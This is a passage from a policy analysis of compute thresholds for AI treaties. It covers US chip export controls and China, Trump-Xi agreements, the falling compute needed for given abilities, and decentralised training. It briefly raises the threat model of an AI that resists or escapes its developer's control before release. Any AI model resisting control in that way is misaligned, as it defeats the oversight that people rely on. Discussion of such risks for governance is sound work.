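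The American order of 2023 set the separate biology threshold shown in the second row. Soon afterwards xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, exceeded it about sixfold, and the example's figure of 6 × 10^23 comes from this model. Hooker thinks xTrimoPGLM and similar models were no more dangerous than their predecessors, so the threshold may have been too low. It was also easy to avoid, because a developer could keep biological data just under half of the total and face only the general threshold of 10^26. Galactica-120B, a general science model, had some of the relevant abilities but would probably not have counted as biological.

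Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 FLOP would close that loophole, but it would also cover any language model that cost about $125,000 to train. A capability test can separate the dangerous biology model from harmless ones of the same size, as long as somebody thinks to test it. A chatbot test made up of written questions and answers might well miss a model that outputs protein sequences.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that would defeat most of these rules. In it, a developer owns a powerful agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they might be. Rules that cover the whole organisation can deal with the combination, but only if one organisation owns both models.

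### Testing a model that does not exist yet

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that nobody can test a model until a developer has built it, and that testers then need access to it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a first filter, regulators would have to test every new model. That would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models unlikely to be dangerous, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. User numbers and evidence of harm are available only after release. Heim and Koessler see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds, so they consider it misguided to ask whether they are better.

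Hooker argues that knowing a FLOP count in advance is of little use when nobody can predict which abilities will come with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to spending, which, like compute, a regulator can know before training and which also spares small developers. Transformer responds that spending tracks a model's performance less closely than compute does. This is probably true of individual models, but it matters less if the aim is only to identify the few organisations likely to build the most capable ones.

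The defenders' reply matters more for some dangers than for others. A test before release comes early enough to stop criminals from misusing a model, but it could come too late for MIRI's main fear, a model that resists control before it is released. Access is also harder under a treaty, because no government can order a rival country's laboratory to hand over its model the way a national regulator can order a company to.

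### Combining triggers

Most of these writers would accept a mix of compute and other triggers. Transformer suggests testing any model that exceeds a compute or cost threshold, or that has abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. It calls the last condition "a bit of a fudge", but a necessary one in such a fast-moving industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a law that would regulate all of a developer's risky activities once it trains one model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step.

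The reach of a rule with several conditions depends heavily on whether they are joined by "and" or "or". California joins its compute and revenue conditions with "and". Under a treaty that did the same, a state could escape the rule by avoiding just one condition, and a military laboratory with no revenue would be exempt automatically. With "or", a state would have to stay below every threshold to escape. That is safer, but inspectors would have more to check, and the developer of the harmless biology model might have to submit to tests designed for other developers.

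Governments could also use different triggers for different purposes: compute or chip numbers to decide where to look, a list of organisations to decide who has to report, and capability tests to decide what happens next. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would use a common index of model abilities to adjust limits on research computing. They would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, estimated by independent assessors, and give 1% existential risk per company per month as an example. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would pose a total risk of about 11%. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective, and so easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

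*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure itself, as well as updating the number. Replacing the measure would be harder under a treaty than under a state law. Governments might let a technical body lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but they would be much less willing to let it switch from FLOP to spending or test scores, because that could change which country's developers the treaty restricts most. Compute at least has some support in both the United States and China, since *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that a group of influential Chinese scholars has also called for compute thresholds.

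## The case for using chip supply as leverage, and China's objection

The US can restrict chip sales without China's agreement, whereas a ceiling, a reporting threshold or a cap on research computing binds China only if its government agrees to it. Many American officials would therefore use control of chips to stay ahead of China first and leave a treaty for later, if they want one at all. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a recent version of this view from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in November called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

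### Why some would put the lead first

Steinfeld (2025) writes that President Biden's administration saw limits on semiconductor technology as key to slowing China's technical development, and through it China's military. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) says Biden's staff spent two years preparing the export controls because they believed America's lead in AI was at stake. They knew they would have to force allies to comply and might hurt the sales of American companies such as Nvidia.

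The best argument for starting with chips is that export controls don't need China's agreement. A treaty would need both that agreement and a way to detect cheating. Licensing rules reduce the number of chips Chinese companies can get, though smuggling weakens the effect. The US can also offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. Without them, it would have to offer mostly limits on its own companies. And as Parrack argues, a country with a large advantage in computing can slow down without falling behind.

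One set of chip controls can't easily serve every purpose. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three rival aims of American chip policy: control, to lock in a US monopoly on advanced AI; promotion, to spread American technology by selling it widely; and leverage, to trade access to chips for concessions. A government that intends to keep its monopoly can't credibly offer to give it up in return for a treaty, and if it sells chips freely, it has little left to withhold.

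### Which chips China may buy

American policy has moved between these aims. In July 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the White House assured Nvidia that it would license sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since 15 January 2026, it has considered applications to sell China the much faster H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

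BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

**TPP = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the same when calculated with 8-bit numbers, so each chip gets a single rating, which a treaty could also use. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider chips with a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100, if their memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

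An exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the US must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

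The volume condition sets no fixed limit. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive 500,000. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about three times the estimate for Grok 4. The rule therefore protects an American lead but, unless officials refuse licences, does not hold China below any of the ceilings in the treaty proposals.

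BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for faster chips. It applies the same presumption to sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for Shenzhen than for Singapore. Guidance from May 2026, summarised on the legal news site Mondaq, confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese customers had ordered few of them.

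### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent better chips instead of buying them. BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, which filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

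In a press release of 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the export controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Unusually, BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. A former State Department official quoted by TechSpot took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end.

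Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later.

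The limit equals about 760 H100s. A Chinese company that rented that many could perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice MIRI's proposed ceiling but a little less than DeepSeek used for V3. In a year it could perform just under 10^25. So the US already has a compute threshold of sorts, which it applies to foreign customers but not to its own companies. A customer might get around the limit by renting slightly less than that amount from each of several unconnected providers, but for a large training run this would help only if the work could be split between sites.

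The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the chips might be diverted. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this requirement. The same document formally removes most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model parameters.

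### China's objection

The Chinese government regards measures like these as containment. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the US, of trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. His charge covered much more than chips, but BIS's January rule gives it some support. The rule refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are partly meant to keep the buyer's advanced computing from exceeding that of the US.

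A Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect a compute treaty of having the same purpose. Its effect would depend on what it limits. An equal percentage cap on research computing would leave the American advantage intact. A low ceiling on training runs would hold the leader back more, since Chinese companies could reach 10^24 FLOP as easily as American ones and neither could exceed it, though American companies would keep any stronger models they had already trained. On paper, MIRI's severe treaty is therefore less open to the Chinese objection than the milder pacing plans.

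Beijing has responded by trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that in autumn 2025 China's internet regulator once again told companies not to buy from Nvidia. *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China to American chips*, a Washington Times opinion piece published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, observed that American and Chinese policies were both blocking the sales.

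None of this means that China rejects agreements on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars, argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, because each country could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. The paper considers checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and calls for them to come from research that both countries trust. Joint research of this kind would be hard to begin while one country was threatening the other's chip supply.

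### Goldstein and Salib's threat

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept much of the Chinese objection but still favor pressure. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the US should be ready to threaten "throttling", a restriction of trade, to get a deal under which both countries slow down. This differs from putting the lead first because the pressure is meant to produce an agreement.

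Suppose the US has nine times China's computing power and both totals grow 4.1-fold a year. The ratio stays at nine to one with or without an equal percentage cap, so China gains nothing in relative terms by signing. Now suppose China faces a threat of tighter chip supply that would halve its growth factor if it doesn't sign. Without a deal, the ratio would reach 18 to one after a year and 36 to one after two, so China might prefer a cap that kept the ratio at nine to one.

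China would still be in second place, though, and Goldstein and Salib themselves assume it won't accept that permanently. The US would probably have to offer a narrower gap as well as threaten a wider one. If China could spend 20% of its computing on capabilities research and the US agreed to use only twice as much computing for its own, American companies would have to keep their share to about 4%. A US government that values its lead might find those terms harder to accept than China would find the threat.

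### Whether the threat would work

Chip supply gives the US leverage only if China needs what the US would withhold. China's few H200 orders suggest that its government can do without that chip, or at least wants to. Megaspeed's business suggests that Chinese companies want American computing badly enough to rent it abroad. Both can be true, since companies competing this year are less willing to wait than a government planning for the next decade. The US would therefore have to limit the supply of things China can't soon replace, such as the best chips and the machines for making them. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them. If he is wrong, the US has much less time to use this leverage.

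Many of those things come from American allies. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each control critical steps in the supply chain, as Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out. Successive US governments persuaded them to accept economic losses and Chinese anger for the sake of national security. If Washington then trades away its own controls for other benefits, it will find it harder to persuade them again.

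The threat must also be believable, and China can make threats of its own. In 2025 it responded to US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. The risk consultancy RANE (2025) reported that the resulting shortage disrupted carmakers from April to June and that the White House then rolled back several recent controls, including one on chip-design software. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025) reports a technology policy researcher's similar view that the administration was avoiding controls on chip-making equipment to protect trade talks. Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* treats China's measures on minerals as part of a system of mutual leverage.

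BIS's later rule on affiliates fits this pattern. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the rule within six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, matching the latest extension of the trade truce.

The best counterevidence is the rental rule, which took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders still reached an understanding on military AI, so Washington can evidently tighten controls without ending the talks. But that understanding required little of China, and a demand to slow its AI development would be a much harder test.

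China would also have to believe that supply would continue if it signed. American law allows BIS to issue these rules without notice or public comment, so the United States could break a promise to supply chips as quickly as it could carry out a threat to withhold them. After the reversals on the H20 and the H200, a Chinese official would have good reason to keep building domestic chips even under a deal.

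A treaty would be harder to verify if China relied on its own chips. A licensed H200 comes with an export record, a performance test and a list of its remote users, but a chip designed and made in China comes with none of these, so the US would have to find out about it in some other way. Selling China more chips would preserve some of that information, but it would also give China more computing power for the treaty to limit.

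Export controls probably do more to slow China for a few years than to bring it into a treaty. They have given the US leverage, but it has mostly used that leverage in disputes over tariffs and minerals. Goldstein and Salib's plan would require the US to reserve the leverage for AI and to accept a real limit on American companies in return, neither of which is current policy.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

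The two governments have reached far more modest agreements. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a separate dialogue on AI for November and work on military crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the relationship's stability more durable. The channel doesn't oblige either country to train less, but it could help if an AI system in one country attacked networks in the other and the first country's government wanted to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack.

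CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence". In official US documents, the phrase now covers AI in general, including today's chips and servers. An agreement on "super intelligence" may therefore not be about the uncontrollable systems that MIRI wants to prevent.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement on television the next day but left its scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of "major" military actions. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions other safeguards but doesn't name them. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons,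 so the new agreement appears to extend that principle to more kinds of force.

It would also be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a decision or only approved what a machine proposed. Neither the September nor the November agreement, as reported, includes a compute threshold, a limit on chips or any inspections. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce still to be decided.

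## Whether dangerous abilities will keep needing large training runs

If Trump and Xi or their successors agreed to limit training compute, the limit would protect them only while dangerous models took a lot of compute to train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) breaks this down into two conditions: developers of advanced models must need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and any model they can train below the threshold must be harmless. Better training methods weaken both conditions. Barnett, who works at MIRI, rates progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers would still know how to train models with less compute even if a government confiscated their chips.

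### How closely compute tracks ability

Scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its training compute, commonly take this form:

**error = E + k × compute^(−α)**

E is the error that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate k and α from small training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found an α of 0.093 for small language models, while an earlier DeepMind team found 0.154 using different text. By these estimates, ten times the compute removes 19% to 30% of the error above E.

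Prediction error doesn't directly measure ability, so *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. But compute explained only 32% of the differences in score across all the models. Even within one company, some models used compute 40 times as efficiently as others.

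Compute mattered far more among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of their performance to it, based partly on a comparison of Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They say the compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, which looks too high if it refers to these two. Llama 2 70B took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so an increase that large would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. If OpenAI used less, compute probably explains a smaller share of the gain.

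METR's time horizon is a measure closer to MIRI's fears. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept their methods nearly constant. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. But Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider two families decisive.

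Compute predicts ability well when methods stay the same. A treaty would have to last for years and cover many developers, so how well its threshold works depends on how fast methods change.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The usual estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance falls about threefold a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found this compute halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the rounded figure in its example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

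Later studies mostly give higher rates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They used three Llama families to estimate how much ability rises with compute alone, then credited the remaining progress to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold because the three families, with only twelve models in total, gave such different results. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a fall of about 3.5-fold a year from time horizons.

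MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a simpler approach. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, Scher found the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and drew a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a median of sixteenfold a year and a weighted average of almost sixtyfold. The individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, so a few unusual models strongly affect the results. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable for this reason, though he agreed that threefold was too low. Scher's best guess is twentyfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

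He also checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to run because its answers used many more tokens.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies and estimates the rate at tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Anson Ho, who wrote it and led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

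Controlled experiments give much lower rates of efficiency improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. With at most 10^19 FLOP per run, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, and better text contributed more than three times as much as better model designs. Gundlach and colleagues tested design changes one at a time, extrapolated to larger models, and estimated an improvement of 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning or text written by stronger models.

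Much of the gap exists because Scher and the experiments measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how little compute anyone needs to reproduce an ability that some model already has, using whatever help existing models provide. The experiments come closer to measuring how much the basic methods have improved. Catch-up is the better guide to how long a threshold can contain an ability that already exists. For an ability that no model has yet, catch-up probably overstates the danger, because a developer would have no stronger model to learn from.

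The fall in the price of using AI is separate from these figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running a model that reaches a given score, and Scher quotes its finding that this cost falls five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of that. Lower prices give more users access to an ability, but a treaty inspector can't use them to work out how many operations a training run took.

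### How long a threshold lasts

If the yearly improvement stays constant, the time before an ability fits under a limit is:

**years = log(compute needed now ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly improvement)**

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. One column uses MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The other uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a year. That is the largest group of chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

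| Fall in compute needed per year | Source | Years to reach 10^24 FLOP | Years to reach 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 10 | 14 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6 | 8 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study, rounded | 4 | 6 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2 | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.5 | 2 |

If the compute needed to train a model with the ability falls threefold a year, it drops below the ceiling in about four years. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes two years. In either case, less than two years later, an unmonitored group of 16 H100s could train the model within a year. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were ever enough.

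The rate could change under a treaty. A ban on research would be meant to slow it, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI could speed it up by automating the research. Most of the data behind the table end in 2025, before AI agents did so much of the research.

### Reinforcement learning after the main run

A developer can also improve a model without repeating its main training run. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on the base model GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and maths benchmarks as they would have from ten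 times the pre-training compute.

Further gains from reinforcement learning require increasingly large amounts of compute. Charts from OpenAI in *How well does RL scale?* show that about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised scores on a maths contest from 26% to 88%. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI could make such large increases only because it started from a very low base, and that increases of this size will soon be impractical. His evidence comes from one company and only a few benchmarks.

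Other work supports diminishing returns. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve, on which scores rise quickly and then level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most developers run out of compute long before scores level off. Within the range they can reach, each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. Forecasts from this pattern were accurate for maths up to about twice the compute, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

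A FLOP count can include reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) does this for the Thomson models using the EU's hardware-based method, with each stage calculated separately. Utilisation was 85% for further pre-training, but 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, another 32 chips were used to grade answers during each of those two stages. A treaty would have to specify whether such chips count towards the total.

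Utilisation can be lower still. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training. An inspector who knew only which chips were used and for how long, and assumed 40% utilisation throughout, would overestimate the operations in reinforcement learning by a factor of two to eight.

### More computation when the model runs

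A model can also do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts at each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this on seven difficult benchmarks. Using more inference compute than is typical in published tests brought substantial gains in advanced maths, expert-level questions and cyber tasks, but much smaller gains in health and software engineering. The cyber result matters for a treaty because a tester on a small budget could pass a model that a well-funded attacker would find much more capable. Ord estimates that 100 times more inference typically helps as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

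A count of training FLOP can't include the compute used at inference, since the developer doesn't know how long each future user will run the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all the existing threshold regimes it reviewed tie their duties to training compute and none tie them to inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a possible fix with two thresholds, which would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and any model above perhaps 10^24 whose post-training lets it benefit from long inference. Inspectors would then have to examine how the developer trained a model as well as how much compute the training used.

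Hardware limits offer some protection. Barnett points out that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters can supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. However, chips are getting better at inference. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

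### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation can save even more training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the larger model's training compute, though DistilBERT was a small language model from before the chatbot era. Developers now also rely on synthetic text generated by existing models.

How much of this a FLOP count includes depends on where it starts. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens, then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them:

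| What the treaty counts | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Training the small model | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| That, plus writing the text | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Both, plus training Llama | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Writing the training text takes 17 times as much computation as training the small model, but both together stay under MIRI's limit. Counting Llama's own training would put the small model far over the limit, but the same rule would do this to almost any model trained on text written by a large existing model. A developer could also buy the text or collect it from a public chatbot, and an inspector would then have no record of the computation used to write it.

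Distillation mainly passes on abilities that some model already has. A compute ceiling that stopped anyone from building a stronger model would therefore limit what smaller models could learn this way. It would not prevent distillation from powerful models that companies have already trained, including unreleased ones.

### Why the leaders still buy more chips

Frontier AI companies are acting as if they will keep needing large amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so it is only indirect evidence about training runs. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest known runs since 2010 and finds exponential growth, but estimates for the newest models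 are uncertain. In February, however, Epoch AI observed that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

Many improvements also give their full benefit only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the previous leading design for language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the size of typical notable models in 2023, they estimate that early transformers had a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and amount of training text multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstruct.

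If future improvements also save more compute at larger scales, a ceiling on training would also slow the discovery of better methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers restricted to small runs might never notice its value. But the evidence for this pattern is thin, because Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters and Epoch AI calls their extrapolation heroic. A developer working just below 10^24 FLOP would also still get the full benefit of transformers.

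Developers also need chips to find new methods. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for less than half of developers' spending on research compute, with much of the rest going to experiments and other development work. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experiments are the main limit on progress. They forecast that if OpenAI's compute grows as slowly after 2028 as its own projections imply, agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Their assumption rules out a surge of progress from automated researchers working on a fixed stock of chips, the scenario that worries many supporters of a treaty.

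Patel and Han's results suggest that research on choosing better training text would be much harder to restrict. Such choices produced most of the gains they measured at 10^19 FLOP, and one H100 can complete a run of that size in about seven hours. Automated researchers could test many such choices. Patel and Han caution that careful selection may help large models less, since these have enough capacity to learn from worse text as well.

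### From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities

These studies use benchmarks that lean towards maths, reasoning and general knowledge, and none measures how much compute a model needs before it can help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks often lack realism and that a single score can hide differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better at coding than their overall scores predicted. Developers may also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

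Much recent progress has happened in post-training, but public figures on its compute are too scarce for Epoch AI to reliably estimate the trend in how efficiently post-training uses compute.

The evidence of how abilities spread is more direct for cyberattacks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best freely downloadable model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The comparison doesn't show whether Z.ai needed less compute than the developers of those closed models did.

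Biology may not follow the general trend, because a specialised model trained with as little compute as the protein model xTrimoPGLM could still be dangerous. A falling compute requirement for general models is little help in predicting when a specialised one becomes dangerous.

The superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent doesn't exist, so nobody knows how much compute the first one would take. If it would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would hold for about eight years with training efficiency tripling each year, or four years with it growing tenfold each year. If 10^25 FLOP would be enough, the ceiling would hold for about two years at the slower rate or one year at the faster rate.

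## Whether large training runs must happen in one place

Barnett's condition that developers need large clusters is partly about location. Even if dangerous models keep needing enormous amounts of computation, inspectors could miss the training if developers could divide it among many small sites. How far developers can divide it depends mostly on how much data the sites have to send one another.

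### What a slow link costs

Chips in a training run update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Much of this traffic passes between chips that hold different parts of the same copy of the model, and a developer can keep it local by placing at least one full copy at each site. But in ordinary training the copies must still pool their corrections after every step.

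Even inside one cluster, the slowest messages largely determine the speed of very large training runs, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026). In their largest clusters, OpenAI and Microsoft therefore use a network that spreads each transfer over many paths and routes traffic around failures.

Between sites the delays can be far longer. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 25 gigabits a second, one exchange takes:

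**16 × 10^12 bits ÷ (25 × 10^9 bits per second) = 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes**

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek trained V3 in roughly 235,000 steps. If a developer fits that many steps into 90 days, each takes about 33 seconds. With an 11-minute exchange between sites after every step, the chips would sit idle 95% of the time and the run would last five years. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips would compute for more than four and a half hours between exchanges and sit idle about 4% of the time.

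| Link between sites | One exchange | Total if sites exchange at every step | Total if they exchange every 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home upload, 60 megabits per second | 3 days | 2,000 years | 4 years |
| Business internet, 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 12 years | 9 days |
| 25 gigabits per second | 11 minutes | 5 years | 3.5 days |
| Private fibre, 6 million gigabits per second | 0.03 seconds | 2 hours | 13 seconds |

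These totals cover only the time spent on exchanges. The private fibre is taken from a plan to link company sites, and its figure includes the time light takes to travel 4,800 kilometres.

### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known way to cut the number of exchanges is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023). Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for a few hundred steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes to their copies and apply the result to the shared model, which every site uses to start the next round. In the original experiment, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

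But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging eight diverged copies improves the model less than making eight small corrections together. The loss grows with the number of sites. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a centralised one for the same performance, though nobody has tested anything close to that many sites.

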